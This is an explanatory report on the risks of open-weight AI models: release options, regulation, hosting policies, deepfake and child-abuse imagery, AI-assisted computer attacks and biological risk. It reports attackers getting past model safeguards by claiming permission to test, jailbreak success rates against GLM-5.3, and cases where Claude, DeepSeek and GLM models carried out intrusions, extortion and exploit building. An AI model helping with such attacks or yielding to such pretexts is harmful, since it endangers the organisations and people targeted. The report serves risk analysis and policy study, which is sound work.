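A developer has options between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing. It can delay the release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A delay is useful if someone uses the time, for example to fix software flaws that the model can find, but it doesn't help with a danger that will be just as great two weeks later.

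In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a closed service, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights later if the results are acceptable. The developer can then monitor use and withdraw the model during the period when surprises are most likely, but a patient attacker has an incentive to behave well until the weights are published. A developer can also give users part of the model and run the rest on its own servers, but this is slower, and researchers don't know how hard it would be to reconstruct the missing part of a large model. Encrypting the model so that it works only with the developer's cooperation is practical for models with tens of millions of weights, but GLM-5.3 has thousands of times as many.

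Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that developers might in future release the weights of some models only to verified users, for approved purposes. Vetting protects the weights only until one recipient leaks them, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA. Access through a closed service, which Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview, is safer. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that could make it easier to give trusted users the complete model and everyone else a reduced one. The developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, then removes that part from the public version. The public would keep most of the benefits of open weights, but the safeguard works only if the missing knowledge is hard to put back.

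Withholding the weights is the only option that keeps every safeguard, but it denies the public all the benefits of a local copy. Its effect also depends on what competitors do. Özcan and colleagues give an example from May 2025, when Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because of the risk from weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those scores don't show that R1 was equally useful for weapons, but neither company had to meet a common standard that would have shown whether it was. The report proposes a tiered system, in which more capable models face stricter conditions and developers publish weights only when they can show that the risks are manageable.

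### The law in Europe, the United States and China

The European Union has the strongest rules. Its AI Act covers both open and closed general-purpose models, but exempts open-source ones from some of the paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took a little over half that many operations. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models will fall below a threshold based on computing power.

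A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor an open-weight model after release, and emphasizes safeguards and documentation beforehand. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). These powers could stop a company from offering a dangerous model in Europe, but they can't recall copies already downloaded.

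The United States has leaned towards encouraging open weights. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's reporting requirements for advanced AI in January 2025, and when Özcan and colleagues compared the rules that July, they found no binding federal framework specifically for open-weight models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since gone further, requiring large developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. Amodei, whose company supported both laws, stresses that they exempt smaller firms. Neither law bans publishing weights. California's applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and a model like Kimi K2.5 would fall well below that threshold.

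Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so Chinese rules may matter most. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights more than on testing for dangerous abilities. That may change, as China's economic planning agency promised in November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system (ifeng, 2026, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*). A standard that covered the decision to publish weights would affect what people everywhere can download.

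### What hosting sites do

Until such rules exist, the sites that distribute models hold much of the practical control. Hugging Face does not take a model down just because its safeguards have been removed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found thousands of openly labelled "uncensored" versions of advanced models there, including hundreds based on gpt-oss.

Hugging Face's rules focus on particular harms. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), an outside record of those rules, says uploaders must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people could use their content to make child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. The policy also restricts content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, and lets the site moderate other kinds of content as the technology changes. A model that will answer any question about poisons doesn't clearly fall under any of these rules.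 There are fair reasons to leave such models up, since safety researchers study them and many users only want a model that doesn't refuse harmless requests. But these models also save attackers the work of removing the refusals themselves.

Enforcement is also patchy. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of models that appeared to break its rules, the company removed some and left others, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Banning a model from one site also does not keep it out of circulation. After the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, its users organised to save them and uploaded the collection to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes.

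## Sexual deepfakes made with open image models

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, usually made without their consent. They are the clearest case so far of open models enabling widespread harm. Many people want such images, the models run on home computers, and most users need little skill. There are a great many victims, nearly all women and girls.

### From DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion

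People made sexual fakes long before 2022, but doing it well took skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes earlier online communities where a few skilled producers used face-swapping software, mostly on famous women.

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a closed service that turned a written description into a nearly photographic image. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked requests for explicit content or named celebrities, screened the results and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got some sexual images from DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

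Four months later the startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) described it as similar to DALL-E 2 but without the filters on public figures. The weights leaked before the public release, and by 24 August people were using them to make nude pictures of celebrities, according to a TechCrunch article that Mind Matters (2022) quotes. The official release came with a licence and a program that blocked sexual images, but nobody could enforce the licence on a private computer, and users could easily turn off the blocker.

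Other developers soon published software that trained the model to reproduce a particular person's appearance from a few photographs. This widened the range of possible victims from celebrities to anyone with pictures online.

Stability AI tried to limit misuse in November 2022 by releasing Stable Diffusion 2.0, which made sexual images and pictures of celebrities harder to produce (Fortune, 2022). Artnet News expected users to undo the change quickly, but they could also keep using the old version. The safer version had not replaced version 1.5 about two years later, when people were still downloading the older model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, though most of them may not have wanted it for sexual images.

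### Counting models of real people

That download figure comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which counted models instead of images. The study looked for variants of image models that someone had trained further to depict one identifiable person. Most are small add-on files that work with a base model such as Stable Diffusion.

The researchers first collected every variant on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". About 2,800 users uploaded 34,439 of these variants from November 2022 to December 2024, and one user uploaded 975 of them. People downloaded the variants 14.9 million times. Uploads were still increasing at the end of the period, with almost 2,400 in December 2024.

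The researchers looked more closely at 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight model, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They excluded rarely downloaded variants and labelled the rest by hand from their names and descriptions. About 2,080 depicted real people, and 96% of those people were women. Of the 100 most popular variants tagged "Celebrity", 97 depicted women, mostly actors and musicians. The tag also covered less famous people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

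These figures don't show how many sexual images people made, since a single download can produce any number of them. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so they couldn't check what each variant produced. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people at the time, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what a variant was for, so the share of variants intended for sexual images is unknown. The study also missed variants that people kept private.

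Uploaders and tutorials said a variant could be made with as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hawkins and colleagues call this consumer-grade hardware, but Cui and colleagues consider that much memory out of reach for many users. Someone who downloads a finished variant needs less memory, since a popular version of Stable Diffusion runs in 8 gigabytes. The best open-weight text models need too much memory to run at home (GLM-5.3 needs about 1,500 gigabytes), but hardware is hardly a barrier for image models.

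### What people make, and of whom

Over 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues collected posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask one another for sexual fakes. They identified 24,105 fakes, a third of them videos, and used a commercial detection program to estimate which model had produced each one. The program attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and another 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model from Alibaba. These figures are the program's estimates for a single forum.

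In 55.8% of the items, the person depicted was not a celebrity, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Cui and colleagues see this as a shift towards people whom users know personally. Easier tools probably explain part of the difference, but the earlier research studied a marketplace that allowed only depictions of celebrities, so the two figures are not a fair measure of change.

People on the forum can also cause this harm without being able to make deepfakes themselves. They supply a photograph, and a small group of producers does the work. The most active producer made 780 items. Deleting models from hosting sites has had limited effect on the producers' supply, because an archive keeps copies. Hosts had deleted 63% of the archive's sexual model variants at least once, but all of these remained available.

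### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, publishes the most detailed counts of AI-made material. It confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares this with 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a 2025 figure of 4,586, which would make the increase 38%. AI images were about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, and 97% of the AI images showed girls.

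Videos have increased much faster. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 3,443 videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It suggests that the release of several open-weight video models in 2025 may have contributed, but notes that the count also depends on where the foundation's analysts search and what the public reports.

The same page gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 combined. Of these, 8,029 were from 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, almost all of them still images. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, perhaps because offenders had moved to video, so part of the 40% rise in 2026 is a recovery from a low year. Even so, 6,310 in six months is a much higher rate than in either year.

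Nobody has measured what share of this material comes from open-weight models, but the evidence suggests it is large. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for these offenders. Members of some dark-web forums warn each other against cloud services such as Grok because the provider could trace users, and some forums ban anyone who uses one. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe the arrival of open image models as a "significant step-change". The dark-web evidence comes from offenders who care a great deal about anonymity, so it may not apply to less careful ones.

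The victims include people who suffered abuse years ago. Offenders have trained models on real abuse images, and survivors then find that strangers are making new pictures of them. TechInformed reported in 2023 that offenders could legally download everything they needed. The UK has since made it a crime to adapt or distribute models designed for this purpose (bdnews24.com, 2026), but police can't easily see what is on a computer that never contacts a provider.

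### Nudify services and Grok

Many people who make sexual deepfakes never download a model. "Nudify" websites and apps produce a fake nude from an uploaded photograph, some for as little as six US cents. In September 2023, 34 providers together had over 24 million visitors, according to an analysis by the research company Graphika, cited by Kamachee and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions schools where pupils used such apps on classmates, mostly girls. In a Spanish case in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and 11 boys were involved.

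The largest known burst of sexual deepfakes came from a closed model. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reported that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images of all kinds over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

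*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder, 12,995 were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. Scaled up to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period studied, this comes to about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that probably showed children. Because the sample contained only 101 such images, chance alone could make the estimate of 23,000 wrong by about 20% in either direction. "Sexualised" also includes pictures of people in bikinis, so many of these images were milder than the ones on 4chan.

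X limited the feature on 8 January 2026 and tightened the limits the following week. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of Grok's images on X around the new year, but in under 10% on 13 and 14 January. Grok's own app and website still produced more explicit pictures. The company could have stopped most of this from the start but acted only after a public outcry.

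### How much openness contributed

The Grok case shows that sexual deepfakes can spread on a huge scale without open weights if a company with millions of users puts too few limits on its model. But because the model was closed, X could reduce the abuse for all its users within two weeks. Stability AI could not do the same for the copies of Stable Diffusion on other people's computers.

DALL-E 2 provides the closest evidence of what would have happened without open image models, but that evidence is weak. Stable Diffusion appeared only four months after DALL-E 2. From then on, anyone who wanted sexual images had an easier option than trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards, so the lack of large-scale abuse of DALL-E 2 may partly reflect a lack of attempts.

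Openness probably contributed most to child abuse material, because the people who make it have the strongest reason to avoid any company that could identify them. It also helped people who use only nudify services. Kamachee and colleagues describe how variants of open models power these applications. Without open weights, the operators would have had to train a model or find a company willing to serve them, which would have been harder but not impossible.

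Some open models also contribute far more than others. In searches of Civitai and a related archive, Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan accounted for 41% of the ordinary video-model results and 62% of the sexual ones. For another open-weight model, Mochi 1, the shares were 14% and under 1%. They argue that developers can substantially reduce misuse by filtering sexual content out of the training data and adding safeguards. But Cui and colleagues note that Wan's developers reported filtering out such content. Users retrained the model anyway. Filtering alone seems to do little once a model is good and popular enough for people to make the effort to retrain it.

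### What carries over to mass killing

As early as 2022, some people treated image models as a warning about openly released AI in general, and part of that warning applies to weapons. If an open-weight text model could help someone make a weapon, its safeguards would fail in the same way as those on image models. The surge in deepfakes also shows that past cases can be rare because people lacked the means, since the number of cases rose quickly once the means became easy to get.

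However, an image model's output is itself the harm, whereas advice about a weapon leaves most of the work to the person who receives it. Someone making a deepfake needs no laboratory or materials, can see within minutes whether the attempt worked, and wastes little time or effort if it failed. In the earlier invented example of how the five links combine, 250 people had an unguarded model and 4% of them succeeded. If those 250 people had wanted deepfakes, nearly all of them would have succeeded.

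The motives for making sexual deepfakes are also far more common than the motives for releasing a plague. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging service Telegram circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and military units, and over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. Many people who make these images want sexual gratification or power over someone they know, and may give little thought to the victim's suffering. The number of people who do this is therefore almost no evidence of how many would release a plague.

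The child abuse cases are relevant to Amodei's doubt that disturbed people would have the patience for a long project. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, some offenders use complex techniques that can take months to master. But they get pictures while they learn, which probably makes it much easier to keep going than it would be in a laboratory project that may produce nothing for months.

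## Computer attacks by people with little skill

Like making deepfakes, hacking is done entirely on computers and for motives many people have, usually money. But an attack has several stages, and someone who fails at any one of them usually gets nothing.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker first finds a flaw, a mistake in a program that allows someone to misuse the program, and builds an exploit that takes advantage of it. The attacker then uses the exploit to get into a particular computer, moves through the network to something valuable, and finally makes money from it. Some attackers steal data and demand payment not to publish it. Others use ransomware, a program that encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can sell the key.

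One hard stage can greatly reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a beginner has a 1% chance of building a working exploit and a 50% chance of completing each of the other four stages. The whole attack then has about a one in 1,600 chance of success. If AI raises the chance of building the exploit to 50%, the overall chance becomes one in 32. Most attempts still fail, but an attacker whose software runs unattended can make 32 attempts.

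Many criminals skip the first two stages by using a stolen password, a fraudulent email or an old flaw that the victim never fixed. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that open-weight models let people with basic technical knowledge carry out attacks that would otherwise be beyond them, but notes that criminals could already get ready-made phishing kits and ransomware platforms. Because beginners can use those services, AI adds less to what they can do than it would if they had to work alone.

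AI can now help at every stage. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known flaws, ahead of the closed Claude Fable 5, according to Axios. Anthropic's *n days* says that building exploits used to be the stage that depended most on scarce experts. Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built eight that took full control of a Windows computer, working from 21 fixes without public source code.

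AISI's simulated networks test what happens after an attacker has got in. Mythos Preview completed the office network and, in three out of ten attempts, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. How models would do against defended networks is unknown. Open-weight models have since improved a great deal at this stage of an attack. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the restricted Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's newer simulated networks, at about $42 per successful attack. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not need to remove any safeguards.

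Making money from an attack still seems harder to automate. In July 2026, researchers described a ransomware attack on cloud servers that a language model had apparently run from start to finish. The encrypted data was lost, according to *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026). Victims have little reason to pay for files that the attacker can't restore. In a later attack on European schools, a person did some parts at the keyboard and an AI agent did others (Baciu, *3AM Hits European Schools*).

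### Turning Firefox fixes into exploits

The best test of whether an open-weight model can build exploits is Epoch AI's October 2026 study of GLM-5.3. It concerned the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before it ships the new version, and describes security fixes as ordinary improvements. A skilled reader can still sometimes work out the flaw and attack people who have the old version.

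For each of six Firefox releases, Epoch gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the day of release. The model got one opening instruction, to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and then worked without help (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). It had to recognise which changes concerned security, choose a flaw, and build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor would only have to open the page.

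GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases, which together covered every day from 17 September to 26 October. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, put the computing cost at about $1,000 per release. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. In one attempt, Firefox's other protections blocked its first exploit, so it diagnosed the crashes, dropped approaches that weren't working and added stages until the attack succeeded. Its attacks on the most recent releases also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

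Epoch designed the test to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but the testers contributed more than a beginner would. They knew that the patch gap was worth attacking, chose a goal that the model could check, and built it a realistic offline environment. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including about $6,000 for the six final attacks. Much of the rest paid for research that a criminal would have no reason to repeat. Still, the cost of $1,000 per attack applies to someone who already has a working set-up, which a beginner would have to build or get from somebody else.

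The exploit is also only one stage of a real attack. The six releases were current for less than a week on average. An attacker who needed two days to build the exploit would have had about five more to lure people to the page before the next version arrived, although some people update late. The attacker would still have to use the stolen passwords or login cookies to get something worth money.

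Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on computing for them too. Ament and colleagues think the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

Epoch ran GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Z.ai's own service, and none of them stopped the work, although they could have. The testers had presented the task as a security exercise, as a criminal could have done. In separate tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never past those of the Claude models they tested. A beginner who uses GLM-5.3 through a hosting company can therefore expect little resistance, at least for now.

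### Criminals who used Claude

The best-known criminal cases involve a closed model. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes someone who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped find vulnerable networks, collect passwords and break in. It then went through the stolen files, calculated ransom amounts based on the victims' finances, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

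One person did work that would normally take a team. But Anthropic described the criminal as sophisticated, so the case is better evidence of what AI does for skilled people than of what it does for beginners.

The same report describes a ransomware seller who does seem to have had little skill. This person used Claude to develop several versions and offered them on internet forums for $400 to $1,200 each. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written or repaired essential parts of the malware, such as the encryption, without AI. AI clearly supplied missing technical knowledge in this case, but it is less clear how much harm followed, because buyers still had to get into somebody's network.

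Neither criminal needed open weights, since both used Claude, a closed model. Anthropic could therefore study what they had done and ban their accounts, but by then the extortionist had already attacked 17 organisations. A ban also protects people less if the banned user can switch to an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

Anthropic's later cases suggest that attackers would often lose little by such a switch. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and selected as notable rather than typical. The attackers used models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, and only one case, of illicit distillation, involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models. Since GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, open-weight substitutes already exist for some of the models that criminals use.

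### Attacks with open-weight models in 2026

Hackers noticed these substitutes quickly. In June 2026 people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own restrictions. These discussions are weak evidence that attacks succeeded, but investigators have also found open-weight models being used in real attacks.

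The most informative cases come from the security company CrowdStrike, which examined four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises WIRED's report of the findings. The groups mostly used Claude, but also used DeepSeek's open-weight models. A group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 organisations connected with healthcare in Argentina. It used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with one agent directing the steps of an attack and another carrying them out. A Chinese-speaking group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia.

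The other two groups had less skill. The Indonesian-speaking group was the least sophisticated of the four and relied on basic tools that anyone could find online. It still compromised several Indonesian government sites, a Bangladeshi one and some private targets. A Russian-speaking group that seemed to want money also succeeded with basic tools. These attacks are the best evidence among the 2026 cases that people with limited skill can carry out real attacks with AI, but CrowdStrike could not observe what the same groups would have managed without AI.

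The targets were also easy. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that the groups used no new exploits and relied on common security failings that the victims could have prevented. People did some of the early probing, then had the AI carry out the attack on a large scale. In almost all cases the groups used older models. Attackers don't need frontier models for this kind of crime, so it matters little whether open-weight models are three months behind the frontier or seven.

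All four groups got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to have permission to test the target's security. They also used several models to exploit differences in safeguards, so an open-weight model could be useful to them even when they did most of the work with Claude. CrowdStrike could examine these groups only because they left their own servers open to the public. The sample therefore overrepresents careless attackers and may make AI-assisted hackers look less competent than they are.

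DeepSeek's models also appear in attacks by more capable people. In July 2026, Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reported on a Chinese-speaking attacker who used them against organisations in Asia. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how, in October, a China-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda combined DeepSeek and another commercial model with ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI agents. The group targeted more than 200 organisations and broke deeply into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). No government or victim had publicly confirmed this when CrowdStrike published its account.

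These cases show that attackers use models whose weights are public, but not that publishing the weights made the attacks possible, because the attackers may have used DeepSeek's own service. If DeepSeek began to refuse such work, however, they could keep using the same model through another host or on a rented machine.

### PHP2Shell

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Two critical flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, became public in October 2026. They could let an outsider run commands on a web server.

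The PHP flaws were more than a decade old, and exploiting them was harder than finding them. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the problem. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif built working exploits with some help from AI. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) adds that the researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to audit the code. The researchers were professionals, so the discovery is evidence of what AI adds to existing skill.

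Calif reported its findings privately to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and they agreed to keep them secret until the fixes were ready. Details leaked anyway, which turned a planned update into an emergency, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). The Foundation released the fixes on 21 October. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to build their own exploits before website owners could install the fixes. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

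Attackers had begun before the fixes came out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and says that mass activity began soon after the release. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported successful mass exploitation of real servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

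Victims came to light within days. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 28 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws, and that it gave federal agencies until the next day to install the fixes. The monitoring company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October. In one case, attackers stole password data and the secrets used for two-step logins from a European government body and left signs that they had used AI agents, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026).

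The most serious case was a campaign against firewalls, which are meant to keep intruders out of a network. According to findings by the security company Dream, reported in Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026), the attacker started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed it to 240 that looked vulnerable in four countries, and broke into 24 of them. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) gives the number as 25. On 22 of the 24, the attacker only installed a way to get back in later. The other two appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation, and from those the attacker also took account credentials and private keys.

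Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code and used DeepSeek and Kimi, but did not establish how much each contributed. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese group based on the language, the tools and the choice of AI models. These clues are fairly weak, because people all over the world use DeepSeek and Kimi. But the attacker was clearly not a beginner. Many experts had said that most uses of PHP2Shell would need an exploit adapted to the target. This attacker used a private exploit designed for that type of firewall and combined it with another flaw to take full control.

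Most of these break-ins happened on 23 and 24 October, before the reassuring reports of 26 October. Others may still be undiscovered, since a victim would not notice an intruder who only leaves a way back in. According to Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026), a related flaw reported on 23 November reopened the same line of attack.

On 3 December Irei was still asking whether the security industry had overreacted. Fast patching and temporary shutdowns probably prevented some attacks, so the low number of known victims doesn't settle the question. But it is evidence against the fear that a famous flaw and widely available AI would be enough for thousands of beginners to break into websites within days. Having to adapt the exploit to each target seems to have been a real obstacle, at least with the models and tools available in October.

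### Whether beginners or skilled criminals gain more

In 2024, Meta tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, helped 62 of its own employees carry out simulated computer attacks. Half were experienced in hacking and half were not. Everyone first attempted one attack with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. Meta found no significant improvement in how many stages people completed.

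The trial was too small to detect a modest effect, and because everyone worked without the model first, practice or tiredness could have changed their results with it. The trial also tested a chatbot that gave advice, whereas GLM-5.3 can work alone for two days, so a beginner using it needs to understand far less of what it is doing. The null result from 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the uplift from open-weight models at the end of 2026.

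*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous by late 2027. CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, so its forecasts deserve some caution, but the success of its two less skilled groups is consistent with this forecast.

AI has also helped skilled attackers, mainly by letting them do more. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop advanced malware, though other changes may have contributed. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had Claude do 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations, while people made a few important decisions. Experts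 can also recognise a model's mistakes, and they already know how to use the access it gets them.

Whether beginners or skilled attackers gain more from AI depends on whether one counts relative or absolute gains. Suppose 1,000 beginners each attempt one attack a year and 1% succeed, while 20 skilled groups each break into 50 organisations a year. If AI makes the beginners ten times as successful and doubles the number of organisations each skilled group can break into, the beginners go from 10 victims to 100 and the skilled groups from 1,000 to 2,000. The beginners gain more in relative terms, but the skilled groups account for more than 90% of the additional victims.

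For ordinary crime, the absolute number of attacks matters more, so the main effect of AI to date is probably that capable criminals and states attack more often. Beginners matter more to the question of whether AI closes the gap between intent and capability. A professional extortionist wants the victim to survive and pay, and may avoid targets that would bring a strong police response. Someone who only wants to shut down a hospital has no such reason for restraint, and until recently usually lacked the skill.

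Crime statistics can't yet show how common these attacks have become. The FBI received about 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, a third more than the year before. Most of those losses came from fraud rather than hacking. The FBI recorded only $12.5 million in ransomware losses, while the research company Chainalysis traced about $814 million in ransom payments worldwide that year. The two figures cover different areas, but much of the gap comes from victims who never tell the FBI or give no amount. When the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware gang's network in 2022, it found that only about a fifth of the gang's victims had contacted the police.

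Chainalysis's total for ransomware payments in 2024 was 35% lower than in 2023, even though millions of people had started using chatbots. Police action against the largest gangs and victims' growing refusal to pay probably explain much of the fall, and they may have hidden any increase due to AI. The 2024 figures also predate every open-weight model that can build an exploit by itself. Even the totals for 2026 will be hard to interpret, because victims rarely know how skilled the intruder was or whether a model helped.

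## Biological weapons and the limits of written help

Biological attacks are much rarer than computer crime and have killed very few people, but biology dominates the argument about widely available AI because, as Joy pointed out, an organism can reproduce. If everyone who catches a contagious disease infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new ones in the twentieth round of infection. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but the toll still doesn't depend on how much of the agent the attacker made.

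Very small probabilities therefore matter. An attempt with a one in 10,000 chance of killing ten million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, far more than any truck attack. Almost all such attempts would kill nobody. Probabilities this small are nearly impossible to measure, because no experiment can involve enough people to tell one in 10,000 from one in a million, so researchers test single steps and infer the rest.

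### What an attacker needs besides instructions

A biological attack requires information, a plan, laboratory skill, materials and a way to release the agent. The information includes which organisms are dangerous and what scientists have published about them. The plan turns this into ordered steps, with the equipment needed for each and an alternative if a step fails. Language models are good at providing both because both are text.

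Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing and struggle to put it into words. An experienced biologist can tell when cells look unhealthy, and keeps bacteria and mould out of a culture by habit. A chatbot can describe the signs and the techniques and comment on a photograph, but the user still has to do the work by hand.

An attacker needs materials, including the organism or its DNA, equipment, supplies and somewhere private to use them. The attacker must then expose people to enough of the agent while it can still infect them, which is hard to practice. Aum Shinrikyo had money and a trained virologist but sprayed a nearly harmless strain.

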